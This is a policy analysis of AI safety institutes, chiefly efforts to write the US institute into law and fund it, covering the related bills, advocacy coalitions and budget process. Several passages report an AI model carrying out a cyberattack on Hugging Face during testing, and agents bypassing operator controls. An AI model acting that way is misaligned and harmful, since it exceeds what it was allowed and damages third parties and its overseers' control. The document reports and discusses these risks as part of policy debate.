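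The case against relying on companies grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Ten House members from both parties later complained that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for roughly a week. Their letter, quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, said that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting". The delay matters more than any suspicion of dishonesty, because even an honest company cannot report what it has not noticed.

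The case against relying on allies also looks stronger since the White House interrupted UK AISI's access to new American models in September 2026. However, Britain lost that access despite having one of the world's best-funded institutes, so expertise does not guarantee access, though it does let a government understand the models it can access.

Hiring is another difficulty. Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". That would bring in current knowledge, but some testers would probably expect to work afterwards for the companies whose models they had tested.

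UK AISI shows that a government can overcome the problem. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, says that the institute earned enough trust from developers to test models before release, and that no other independent body has had such access. This makes state knowledge the best supported of the six arguments. It does not depend on an economic forecast, and it applies whether AI proves very dangerous or only moderately so. Its main weakness is that ministers and presidents can ignore their own experts, as happened to the US institute during the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6.

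### National security

Advanced AI could help people attack computer networks or make biological and chemical weapons, and it could act against its operators' wishes. Protecting the public from these threats is the state's job, and testing for them can require secret knowledge that companies don't have. Advocates conclude that the state should run the tests.

The national security argument appeals to people with very different worries. The Strategist's article lists cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and calls them "fundamentally national security issues". In Washington, the term also covers competition with China. The Senate bill would require safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats, and would bar organisations controlled by foreign adversaries from using NIST's resources. The US institute has compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI with leading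 American models and considered the implications for national security.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks and loss of control, since the attack on Hugging Face involved both. In October 2026, the US institute, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents. The practices cover AI agents that take actions nobody instructed them to take and bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

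For biological and chemical weapons, the advocates' public case consists mainly of warnings about what models could make possible. The Australian minister Andrew Charlton has acknowledged that governments "cannot yet fully evidence" the risks of the most advanced AI, but argues that by the time the evidence is undeniable, it may be too late to act. That is a good reason to spend a modest amount on testing, because an unnecessary institute would cost little compared with the harm from a weapon nobody anticipated. But the argument doesn't help much in deciding how much to spend, since the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution.

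Critics can also ask whether an institute would have prevented the incidents that advocates cite. Britain and the United States both had institutes when OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face. The attack happened during a company test, whereas pre-deployment testing usually covers models that are nearly ready for release. An institute could help earlier, but only if developers gave it access to models still in development.

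### Does an institute pay for itself?

The most ambitious economic case comes from Australia, where Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) asked the Treasury for A$8 million to A$50 million a year for an AI safety institute. It argued that AI could add A$45 billion to A$600 billion a year to the economy by 2030, but that public distrust was holding back adoption and an institute would build trust. The institute would cost only 0.001 to 0.1 percent of that gain.

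The percentages are correct, but they compare the cost of an institute with the value of AI as a whole. Australia would get most of that value without an institute.

The range also combines estimates of different things. The A$45 billion figure comes from Microsoft and Tech Council of Australia's *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), which covers only generative AI. The A$600 billion figure apparently comes from McKinsey's *Australia's automation opportunity*, which also includes advanced robotics. An institute that tests AI models would have little influence on whether businesses adopt robots.

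Good Ancestors' main evidence about trust is that fast adoption would be worth 156 percent more than slow adoption. This figure also comes from Microsoft and the Tech Council, whose researchers estimated that generative AI could automate or assist with 44 percent of working time. If Australia used 13 percent of this potential by 2030, they estimated, the gain would be A$45 billion a year, rising to A$75 billion at 21 percent and A$115 billion at 33 percent. The 156 percent is the difference between the lowest and highest of these estimates.

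The researchers based these adoption rates on how quickly Australians had taken up the internet. They listed developing trust among the challenges but did not include it in the calculation. Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* nevertheless presents the whole difference as a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". The Tech Council confirmed to a parliamentary committee in New South Wales that the research had not been peer reviewed.

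Other economists expect the gains to take longer. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology*, an interim report from the Australian government's economic advisory body, puts the likely gain at more than A$116 billion over a decade, though the Commission stresses that there is "considerable uncertainty". In August 2026, EY's *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia* estimated A$95 billion to A$116 billion over the following ten years. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, is more sceptical. In the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025), he criticised OpenAI for using the A$115 billion figure on weak evidence. He cited research showing that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for less than 5 percent of working hours.

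Even so, an institute would not have to achieve much to be worth its cost. The gap between slow and fast adoption in the Microsoft study is A$70 billion a year. An institute costing A$50 million would break even if it produced benefits worth 0.07 percent of that gap. If the true gap were a tenth as large, the break-even share would be 0.7 percent.

To make the economic argument, advocates therefore need some evidence that an institute increases adoption at all, but they do not need enormous forecasts. Good Ancestors gives no such evidence in the summary of its submission. It says that 69 percent of Australians are apprehensive about AI, the highest share in the world. This is evidence of a problem, but people who have never heard of an institute are unlikely to trust AI more because it exists. Any effect would probably come through large buyers and regulators who read the institute's findings.

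Good Ancestors also predicted that the global market for AI assurance technology (tools for testing and managing AI systems) would reach US$276 billion by 2030, and that Australia could win a share. Six months earlier, Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) said Britain could capture "a disproportionate share" of the same market, partly because of its institute. Advocates in any country with an institute could make the same claim, but those countries cannot all win a disproportionate share.

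A simpler version of the argument avoids these forecasts. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the member of parliament Kate Chaney compared a cost of up to A$100 million a year with a federal budget of A$735 billion. This shows that Australia can afford a larger institute, though the same is true of many other worthwhile projects. ADM+S's *Red warning light*, a commentary from an Australian research centre, puts the institute's actual budget at A$29.4 million over four years. That four-year total is slightly below the lowest annual figure that Good Ancestors proposed.

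### Continuity

Testing advanced models takes time to learn and depends on staff, tools and relationships with companies. Much of this capacity is lost if each new government closes its predecessor's institute and founds another, but writing the institute into law would preserve it. Representative Jay Obernolte made this case in January 2026, when he called it "unhealthy" for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Kratsios, who works for the president, agreed that writing the US institute into law was important.

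The argument works well with a new government because it does not require anyone to praise the previous one. Obernolte could say that the institute had kept many of its functions under both presidents, and Republicans could support it as their own.

The argument for establishing the institute in law is weakened by the fact that the US institute kept testing models through the change of president in 2025 without any law protecting it. Much of the later disruption happened within a single administration. The White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, according to Transformer. A successor resigned after a few months, according to 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian account of an Associated Press report. A law that only established the institute would not have prevented either departure.

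Advocates can answer that an institute with a secure future would hire and keep good people more easily, a point Transformer makes about Obernolte's bill. This is plausible, since experts giving up much higher salaries will want to know that the job will last. But leadership changes and political interference can also drive people away, so the law would have to protect the institute's independence as well as its existence.

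### From safety to security and competitiveness

Advocates gradually changed how they worded these arguments between 2024 and early 2026. In the July 2024 letter, they wrote about safety, trust and adoption. In the October letter, they mentioned national security twice, put more weight on American leadership, and asked for an institute focused on research and pre-deployment testing. By then, companies and trade associations dominated the coalition.

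Britain then replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own in June, a change officials said reflected a focus on innovation and standards. Advocates adapted quickly. In April 2025, Good Ancestors' chief executive suggested that "security" had perhaps been the better name from the start. In February 2026, ARI's president, Brad Carson, supported the new Senate bill, saying it would keep the United States "at the forefront of the global AI race".

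Sources disagree about whether UK AISI's renaming changed more than its vocabulary. The Strategist's article maintains that the institute's priorities hardly changed, because it still studied misuse and loss of control. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and gave affected people fewer ways to challenge its work. These accounts can both be true, because the new name suited research on weapons and cyberattacks, while bias and other social harms, which were part of the original plan for testing, did not clearly fit it.

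The new wording let the same people defend the institutes to governments that disliked talk of AI safety. But an institute that exists to serve security and competitiveness has less reason to listen to the groups that had signed in April 2024 because they cared about consumers and civil rights.

By the autumn of 2026, some advocates had returned to the older language of safety and catastrophic risk. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate that the most advanced systems presented "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and asked for binding rules as well as testing. In November, the technology policy coalition Chamber of Progress called on the next Congress to set "AI safety standards" (Dille, 2026), hoping that the incoming Democratic majority would pay more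 attention to consumer protection. The change followed both new evidence of danger and an election, whose effects are hard to separate. The US government chose different language, issuing an executive order that told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Would an institute duplicate other agencies?

Most governments already have agencies for cybersecurity, intelligence and product safety. A new institute may compete with them for scarce experts and leave companies unsure whom to talk to. In the United States, the NSA has a centre for AI security, and the Department of Energy has supercomputers and national security experts.

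Fox and Leicht answered this objection by proposing a narrow job for the German institute. The Federal Network Agency would supervise the market under the EU's AI Act, and the institute would advise the government on risks to national security. The institute would also do technical research on safety standards but leave writing them to existing bodies.

The American record gives some support to both sides. The US institute contributed its experience of testing frontier models to guidance it issued with the NSA and CISA in October 2026, which shows that agencies can divide the work. Transformer reports that UK AISI routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies miss, which suggests it does more than repeat their work.

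But unclear responsibilities have caused trouble in the US. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the commerce secretary had asked two White House officials to help run the US institute. Six months later, the White House planned to move three of the institute's senior staff into its own offices, and an official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some legislators have considered moving the whole institute to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. The duplication objection is therefore a weak argument against having an institute, though it does justify defining the institute's job carefully.

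### Could the companies capture it?

Regulatory capture happens when a public body starts to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. Araujo, Fort and Guest, in 2024 research cited in *Signals in the Noise*, see this as a lasting problem for AI safety institutes. The institutes need to work closely with developers to get access to their models, and this closeness can make them less willing to support tougher enforcement. Critics can find some support for this concern in the July 2024 letter, which told Congress that there was "no one better than American innovators" to say which guidelines were practical.

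One reply is that companies have less to gain from controlling a body that cannot block a model. This is only partly convincing, because a favourable report from a government tester is still valuable. Stronger legal powers would not solve the problem either. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which is about licensed private bodies that would assess AI systems, warns that mandates without sound institutional design leave oversight open to capture.

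Publication is a better safeguard, since it lets outside experts check the findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates UK AISI's accountability as adequate because the institute publishes evaluation reports and makes its testing software freely available. The US institute has stopped publishing its assessments, so the objection is much harder to answer there.

Capture by politicians is a related danger. 24 Ore reports that critics interviewed by the Associated Press feared the White House could change or soften the US institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. OpenAI has asked for more funding for the institute, perhaps because it sincerely wants competent testing. But an institute that depends on the companies it tests to lobby for its budget has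 a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Do voluntary tests create false reassurance?

Many people will assume that a model is safe if they hear that a government institute has tested it, even though the test may have covered only a few dangers and the institute may have had no way to make the company fix the problems it found. Because the tests are voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could decline them.

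Charlton replies that tests have already revealed alarming behaviour before it could appear in ordinary use. He argued that people whose job is to probe AI systems found these failures, and that they did not find them by luck. This is a fair defence of testing, but it does not address the models and dangers that nobody has tested, where false reassurance would do the most harm.

The science of safety testing is also incomplete. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing the safety of AI agents that act in the real world. If testers find no problems with such an agent, they may therefore have missed some.

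An institute can reduce the risk by publishing what it tested, how much access it had and what it could not examine. Disclaimers such as the British government's refusal to certify any system as safe are easy to overlook, particularly when a company advertises that a government has tested its model. ARI and its allies went further in September 2026 and told the Senate that independent audits of AI models must be mandatory.

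## Putting the US institute into law

Members of Congress have tried in two successive Congresses to give the US institute a basis in law, but had not succeeded by early December 2026. Winning committee approval has been easier than getting a bill through both chambers. One committee in each chamber approved a bill in 2024, and the House science committee approved another in June 2026 with no votes against. To become law, a bill must pass the House and the Senate in identical wording before the two-year Congress ends.

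### The two bills of 2024

Sponsors introduce a bill in their own chamber of Congress, which refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. Most bills stop there. A chair who wants to advance a bill schedules a markup.

The Senate commerce committee was preparing to write the US institute into law through S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, when ARI and ITI sent their July 2024 letter. The bill's sponsors were Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The letter's signatories wanted Congress to make the institute a statutory part of NIST that would work with industry on voluntary standards.

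The committee approved the bill by voice vote in a package with several others, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. In a voice vote, members call out yes or no together. This saves time, but nobody records how each member voted, so the bill's supporters had no count of how many Republicans backed it.

Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who together led the House AI task force, sponsored the House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). The science committee approved it before the October letter.

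In that letter, published by SIIA, the signatories specifically asked the two chambers to agree on a final law that would establish the institute within NIST and give it resources. They wanted it to focus on research and on testing the "resilience and safety" of AI systems before release. They argued that the work was already under way, that other countries were founding institutes, and that a law would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role.

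Congress had about ten weeks left, including an election and the holidays. At that stage the Senate passes most minor bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids days of debate but that any senator can block. Senior members of the responsible committee therefore have much more influence than their individual votes give them.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the commerce committee, was a prominent critic of Biden's AI policy, which he saw as a step towards heavy, European-style regulation. In November 2024 Republicans won the presidency and the Senate, which put Cruz in line to chair the committee. He and his colleagues had little reason to help pass a bill protecting a Biden-era institute, since they could write their own version two months later.

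This is the most likely reason neither bill became law, but it is inferred from timing and incentives. There was no floor vote to show who supported or opposed the bills. Both lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

### A second attempt in the Senate

The sponsors of a lapsed bill have to introduce it again in the next Congress, and any earlier committee vote no longer counts. Cantwell and Young reintroduced theirs on 26 February 2026, almost 14 months after it had lapsed. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them. Cantwell was now the committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party, and could no longer schedule a markup.

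The new Future of AI Innovation Act would authorise the institute to develop guidance and performance benchmarks. MeriTalk reported that NIST would also have to build teams that attack AI systems to find weaknesses and teams that defend them.

Much of the bill has little to do with the institute. Federal science agencies would have to publish at least 20 curated datasets, and the government would hold prize competitions for AI research. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would run shared test facilities that use the national laboratories. Congress's auditors would look for federal rules that hinder AI innovation. This breadth gives more organisations a reason to support the bill and more legislators something to object to.

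Senator Young's office published endorsements from five organisations. Four had signed the October 2024 letter: ARI, SIIA, the Center for Data Innovation and the nonprofit SeedAI. The fifth was the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the bill's testing infrastructure and asked Congress to follow the bill with a law on AI's effects on workers and families.

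Only SIIA and SeedAI mentioned the institute by name. ARI's Brad Carson, who had called authorisation the most important AI policy of late 2024, spoke about national laboratories, standards and the global race. Neither ITI nor any company was among the five. The October 2024 conveners had shown support from 38 companies, though a senator's collection of quotes is not a complete list of supporters.

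Lieu wrote his own bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), dated 21 April. Its first section after the contents page concerns the institute. Two other House proposals attracted more attention that summer, and Obernolte, Lieu's partner in 2024, was the lead author of both.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of almost 270 pages. Legislators publish discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so committees cannot vote on them. Two days earlier the White House had asked for early access to AI models in an executive order, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports.

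The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) contains the most ambitious plan for the institute that legislators have published. Its 27 duties include familiar work such as evaluating American and foreign AI systems and helping to develop voluntary standards. The institute would also take on tasks far from safety testing, such as developing ways to detect AI-generated content, studying weak points in the chip supply chain and, with the Labor Department, keeping a list of occupations that need more training.

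The institute's most important new duty would have been to license and supervise "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would audit frontier developers and judge whether they were managing catastrophic risks adequately. The draft defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crimes or a model that evades control. The institute would have read the audits and could have referred a company to the attorney general.

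The institute would also have had its own income. The director could charge fees to the auditors and to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and spend the money without waiting for the yearly appropriation. The fees could only cover costs, but they would have made the institute harder to underfund.

The supervisory role is hard to reconcile with another clause, which bars any government from regulating companies on the basis of information they give the institute. The drafters would have had to explain how the institute could refer audit findings for enforcement without breaking that rule.

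The draft offered the US institute more money and a wider role than any other proposal, but it split the coalition that had campaigned for authorisation because it would also have overridden some state AI laws. ARI's Carson criticised it, saying that tying state legislators' hands would be "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

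### A narrower bill two weeks later

The draft's size was also a practical problem. A bill goes to every committee whose subjects it covers, and this one would have gone to as many as eight, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The drafters therefore split it into separate bills so that each committee could work on its own part.

The part about the institute became H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which is only 16 pages long in the version of 16 June. Its main section takes its heading, "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", from the title of the 2024 House bill, and one line still uses the institute's old name from the June discussion draft.

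| | Great American AI Act, draft of 2 June 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act, draft of 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Commerce Department, without naming NIST as the home | NIST |
| Duties | 27, including testing, standards, content detection and licensing of auditors | 8, mainly security, evaluation of frontier models and voluntary standards |
| Testing powers | Evaluates American and foreign systems; no power to demand a model | Evaluates American and foreign frontier systems; voluntary agreements with developers for classified and unclassified tests |
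| Enforcement | Can refer audit findings to the attorney general | None |
| Experts hired outside normal civil-service pay rules | No limit | At most 15 |
| Funding ceiling | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 |
| Sunset | 3 years after enactment | 5 years after enactment |
| Studies and reports | Yearly report to Congress | Yearly report to Congress; optional study on moving the institute out of NIST |

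The narrower bill gives the institute a clearer job. The director would have to set up a process for developers to volunteer their models for tests of national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The institute would also have to define "frontier" systems within 180 days. It could update the definition as the technology changes, whereas a threshold written into law could soon be out of date.

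The 15-person hiring limit applies only to scientists and engineers hired under a special power, not to the institute's total staff. That power lets the institute hire outside the usual rules and pay up to the vice president's salary. However, the institute competes with AI companies for these people, and 15 of them would be a small team for testing every leading developer's models.

The bill would also allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move the institute to another agency within the department or make it an agency of its own. Either change might give it a higher rank and more freedom from NIST's procedures. The study would have to include advice on the institute's powers and funding, which could be useful to advocates. The bill does not mention moving the institute to the Energy Department or the White House, which others had discussed.

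Both texts contain a sunset, a date on which the law expires. If Congress passed the narrower bill in December 2026, the institute's legal protection would end in December 2031. The government could keep the institute running by executive decision, as it does now, but advocates would have to persuade Congress again to restore that protection. A sunset can make a bill easier to pass, because doubters know Congress will have to review the result.

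### How much the bill would protect the institute

The AI Security and Innovation Act would stop a president from abolishing the institute before the sunset date. It would also make the institute's mission harder to change, because the director "shall" evaluate frontier systems. An administration that wanted the institute only to promote AI adoption would need Congress to change the law.

It offers less protection against other kinds of interference. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who must be qualified but would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so a removal like the one in April 2026 could happen again.

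The bill also would not guarantee that the public learns what the institute finds. The director would have to publish standards and guidelines but could choose whether to publish evaluations of models. Giving the director this choice matters because the administration stopped such publications the same month, but a director whom the secretary can dismiss at will might not resist an instruction not to publish. Information from a developer would stay secret unless the developer agreed to its release, so a company could block publication of important details in a critical report.

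The bill responds to the complaint that nobody has to listen to the institute. The director would take part in any interagency discussion of AI policy that the president's office convenes, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would have given the institute a formal place in the 2026 discussions about holding back new models, but would not have required anyone to follow its advice.

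The yearly report to Congress may be the most useful provision for outside advocates. The commerce secretary would have to describe the institute's budget, its goals and any shortage of staff. Advocates now have to piece this information together from budget documents and leaks.

### The vote of 25 June

The House Science Committee marked up ten AI bills on 25 June, three weeks after the discussion draft came out. It approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none. Some of the other bills that day received 35 votes, so several members were apparently absent for this one.

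Obernolte first replaced the whole text with an amended version, a common way for a sponsor to make many small corrections at once. The committee described the changes as conforming and technical, then added three amendments from Democrats. Bill Foster's concerned standards for AI agents, and Valerie Foushee's covered research into how models reach their outputs. George Whitesides asked the institute to track the progress of AI systems that do AI research themselves. The 16 June version had concentrated on security threats, so these additions moved the bill closer to the concerns of safety groups.

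The members postponed the hardest questions. Obernolte proposed raising the funding ceiling to $100 million and removing the limit on expert hires, then withdrew both amendments. He called $20 million "insufficient", Roll Call reported, but admitted that nobody yet knew the right figure and expected a better estimate when the bill was ready for the House floor. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, withdrew an amendment on funding and loan repayment, and Foushee withdrew one on child-safety assessments.

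Legislators often offer an amendment and then withdraw it to put an idea on the record without forcing a vote. Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, said in his opening statement that the right figure might be even higher than Obernolte's. But he did not want the amount to "undermine future progress on the bill", and he promised to keep working on the number with the bill's sponsors.

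The unanimous vote therefore shows that members of both parties wanted to establish the institute in law. It is much weaker evidence of how large they wanted it to be, because they agreed to decide its size later.

### What the coalition got

The coalition's central request in 2024 was a law establishing the institute inside NIST. H.R. 9363 would do this, but the Great American AI Act, the larger draft, meets the request only in part. It has the commerce secretary create the institute and work with NIST's laboratories, but does not say that the institute must be part of NIST, perhaps to give the secretary more freedom.

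Companies also got the voluntary approach they had asked for. Under H.R. 9363, the institute could neither regulate nor enforce anything, and no government could regulate developers using information they had given the institute. The institute would also have to consult AI developers before it published any standard, which would give industry the continued "voice" the July 2024 signatories wanted.

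The bill requires the institute to consult developers on standards, but not consumer groups, universities or safety nonprofits. It mentions "non-governmental entities" in connection with research on measuring AI. The larger June draft provides for meetings twice a year with companies and other stakeholders the director considers appropriate. Neither text establishes a consortium like the one through which many of the 2024 signatories already advised NIST. The coalition's civil-society members had therefore helped their industry partners gain a guaranteed consulting role that they did not get themselves.

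The October signatories explicitly asked for pre-deployment testing, but neither House text uses the term. H.R. 9363 would let developers and the institute agree to test a model at any stage, so tests before release could continue. But a future director could meet the legal duty by testing only models already on the market.

The word "safety" does not appear in the June version of H.R. 9363 either. Its list of threats includes cyberattacks, weapons and attempts to steal a model, tamper with it or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The list does not name loss of control, although the director could evaluate any "relevant" system. The institute's leaders could choose to keep studying that danger, but if they stopped, safety groups could not point to a clear duty to continue. The Great American AI Act's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes a model that evades its developer's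 control.

The October signatories had hoped the institute would lead other countries' efforts. H.R. 9363 permits the institute to share information and exchange staff with foreign institutes, except those of adversaries such as China. The bill does not require any cooperation, so it would not by itself bring the United States back into joint testing.

The coalition also asked for certainty and resources. It would get five years of certainty and a funding ceiling of twice the institute's current allocation.

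### Where the FRONTIER Act leaves the institute

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part of the Great American AI Act that dealt with dangerous models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes the bill as part of the framework in the June draft. But the two bills approach the institute very differently.

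The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention the institute. In the June draft, the institute's director would have licensed the private auditors and received companies' reports of serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act gives both jobs to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The commerce secretary would appoint this official and could issue emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model.

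This division benefits the institute because it could remain a scientific body without powers over companies. Industry had asked for this in 2024, and it may persuade developers to show the institute their unreleased models. Obernolte and his colleagues could also advance the popular bill on the institute without waiting for agreement on binding rules.

But the institute could become the weaker of two AI offices in the same department. The under secretary would collect fees from large developers, whereas H.R. 9363 gives the institute no fee income. The under secretary would also receive the audits and incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act has no provision on whether the institute may see them. A commerce secretary could solve this by asking the two offices to work together or by relying on the institute's scientists for technical advice, but neither bill requires this.

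The two bills together create a more serious problem. H.R. 9363 forbids any government to regulate a developer's related activities using information the developer gives the institute. If the institute found in a voluntary test that a model could help someone build a weapon, the commerce secretary might not be able to rely on the company's information when issuing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. A court might distinguish between what the company supplied and what the testers discovered themselves, but the bills do not settle the question. If Congress passes both, it will need to decide whether the promise of confidentiality still applies in an emergency.

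The FRONTIER Act has moved more slowly than the bill on the institute. The House referred it to the energy and commerce committee and the science committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one of its sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September markup and wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face. By mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

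### What can still pass before January

In September, none of the bills approved by the science committee had reached the House floor. Saxena reported that Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" and suggested combining the bills for a vote in December. The day before, 107 House Democrats had asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 or more seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take office on 3 January 2027. Until then, the old Congress can still pass laws in a lame-duck session.

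House Republicans hope to pass Obernolte's legislation in that period, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The report describes an institute with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Those are the terms of the June discussion draft, not the bill the committee approved, so it is unclear which text the Republicans would bring to a vote.

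H.R. 9363 has support from both parties and, on its own, could pass the House under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. A combined bill would be more prominent but would tie the institute to the dispute over state laws, the issue on which ARI and labour unions opposed the June draft. Democrats also have a reason to delay a combined bill, since from January they can write the contested parts themselves. They have much less reason to delay H.R. 9363, which their own committee members supported.

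The Senate is a harder obstacle. It has its own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, and would have to accept the House text or negotiate a common version within a few weeks. One senator could again block a quick vote, and Cruz now chairs the commerce committee.

Sponsors sometimes avoid this problem by adding a small bill to a large one that Congress feels obliged to pass, usually the annual defence bill. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which both House texts would amend, itself passed as part of a defence bill. But this year's defence bill is also in trouble. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over total military spending and Iran, with very little time to resolve them. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says Congress may act on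 AI chip exports before January, but that the scope and timing of other AI laws are uncertain.

Congress is therefore unlikely to authorise the institute before January. For that to happen, the sponsors would probably have to accept the modest bill and leave the larger budget for later.

Every bill that has not become law by 3 January will lapse, including H.R. 9363 despite its unanimous committee vote. The sponsors can introduce the same wording on the first day of the new Congress, but it will need a new number, referral and markup, which took them more than a year last time.

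The Senate bill should have a better chance of a markup. Its lead sponsor, Cantwell, is the senior Democrat on the commerce committee and would normally become its chair, who can schedule markups, a power she lacked in 2026. In the House, Obernolte will be in the minority and will need a Democratic partner to lead a bill, but Trahan and Lieu have each written one with him. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, so the sponsors will need to keep Republican support.

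It is less certain which House committee will be in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a special committee on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming chairs are lobbying against the idea to protect their own committees' authority. If Jeffries creates a special committee with power over legislation, the institute's supporters may have to persuade a new group of members, few of whom will have taken part in the June 2026 vote.

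## Securing money for the US institute

Even if H.R. 9363 became law, the US institute would have to compete for its money every year. Congress gave it $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Coalitions wrote to Congress about funding in each of the last three years, but the institute's appropriation has not grown.

### How the yearly budget is made

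The process starts inside the executive branch, more than a year before any money arrives. NIST proposes a budget to the Commerce Department, which sends its own request to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the president's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation two NIST officials gave in June, already listed the steps for fiscal 2028. Outsiders see little of this stage, but an advocate with good contacts at NIST or the White House can try to get a sum into the official request. A public letter the following spring comes too late to change that request.

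The president's budget request is public and can be very specific. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asked to increase the institute's funding by $16 million, from a base of $11 million to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The money would also create 34 posts, the best paid at about $169,000 a year. With the increase, NIST aimed to publish eight test reports in 2027 instead of four, but the June ban on publishing assessments has since undercut that plan.

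Congress does not have to follow the request. The House and the Senate each have an appropriations committee with 12 subcommittees. In each chamber, the subcommittee for commerce, justice and science writes the bill that funds NIST. The same bill pays for the FBI, NASA and the National Science Foundation.

Each subcommittee has a fixed total to divide, so more money for the institute means less for something else in the bill. For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee set the total for commerce, justice and science at $77.3 billion, $670 million less than the year before. The institute's $10 million is about one dollar in every 7,700. Doubling that would be easy to afford, but appropriators who also have to fund the FBI and NASA may not think about the institute unless somebody brings it up.

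Before the appropriations subcommittees write their bills, individual members of Congress send them lists of programmes they want funded. Rep. Davids's list for fiscal 2027, for example, includes NIST among its commerce requests. A lobbyist who cannot get a meeting with the subcommittee's chair can ask several ordinary members to put NIST's AI work on their lists.

The bill normally funds NIST through a few large accounts. The institute's share appears in an accompanying document, either a committee report or, once the two chambers have reached a deal, a joint explanatory statement. Lobbyists call the instructions in these documents "report language", and small differences in wording matter. In the fiscal 2026 statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million on the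 institute.

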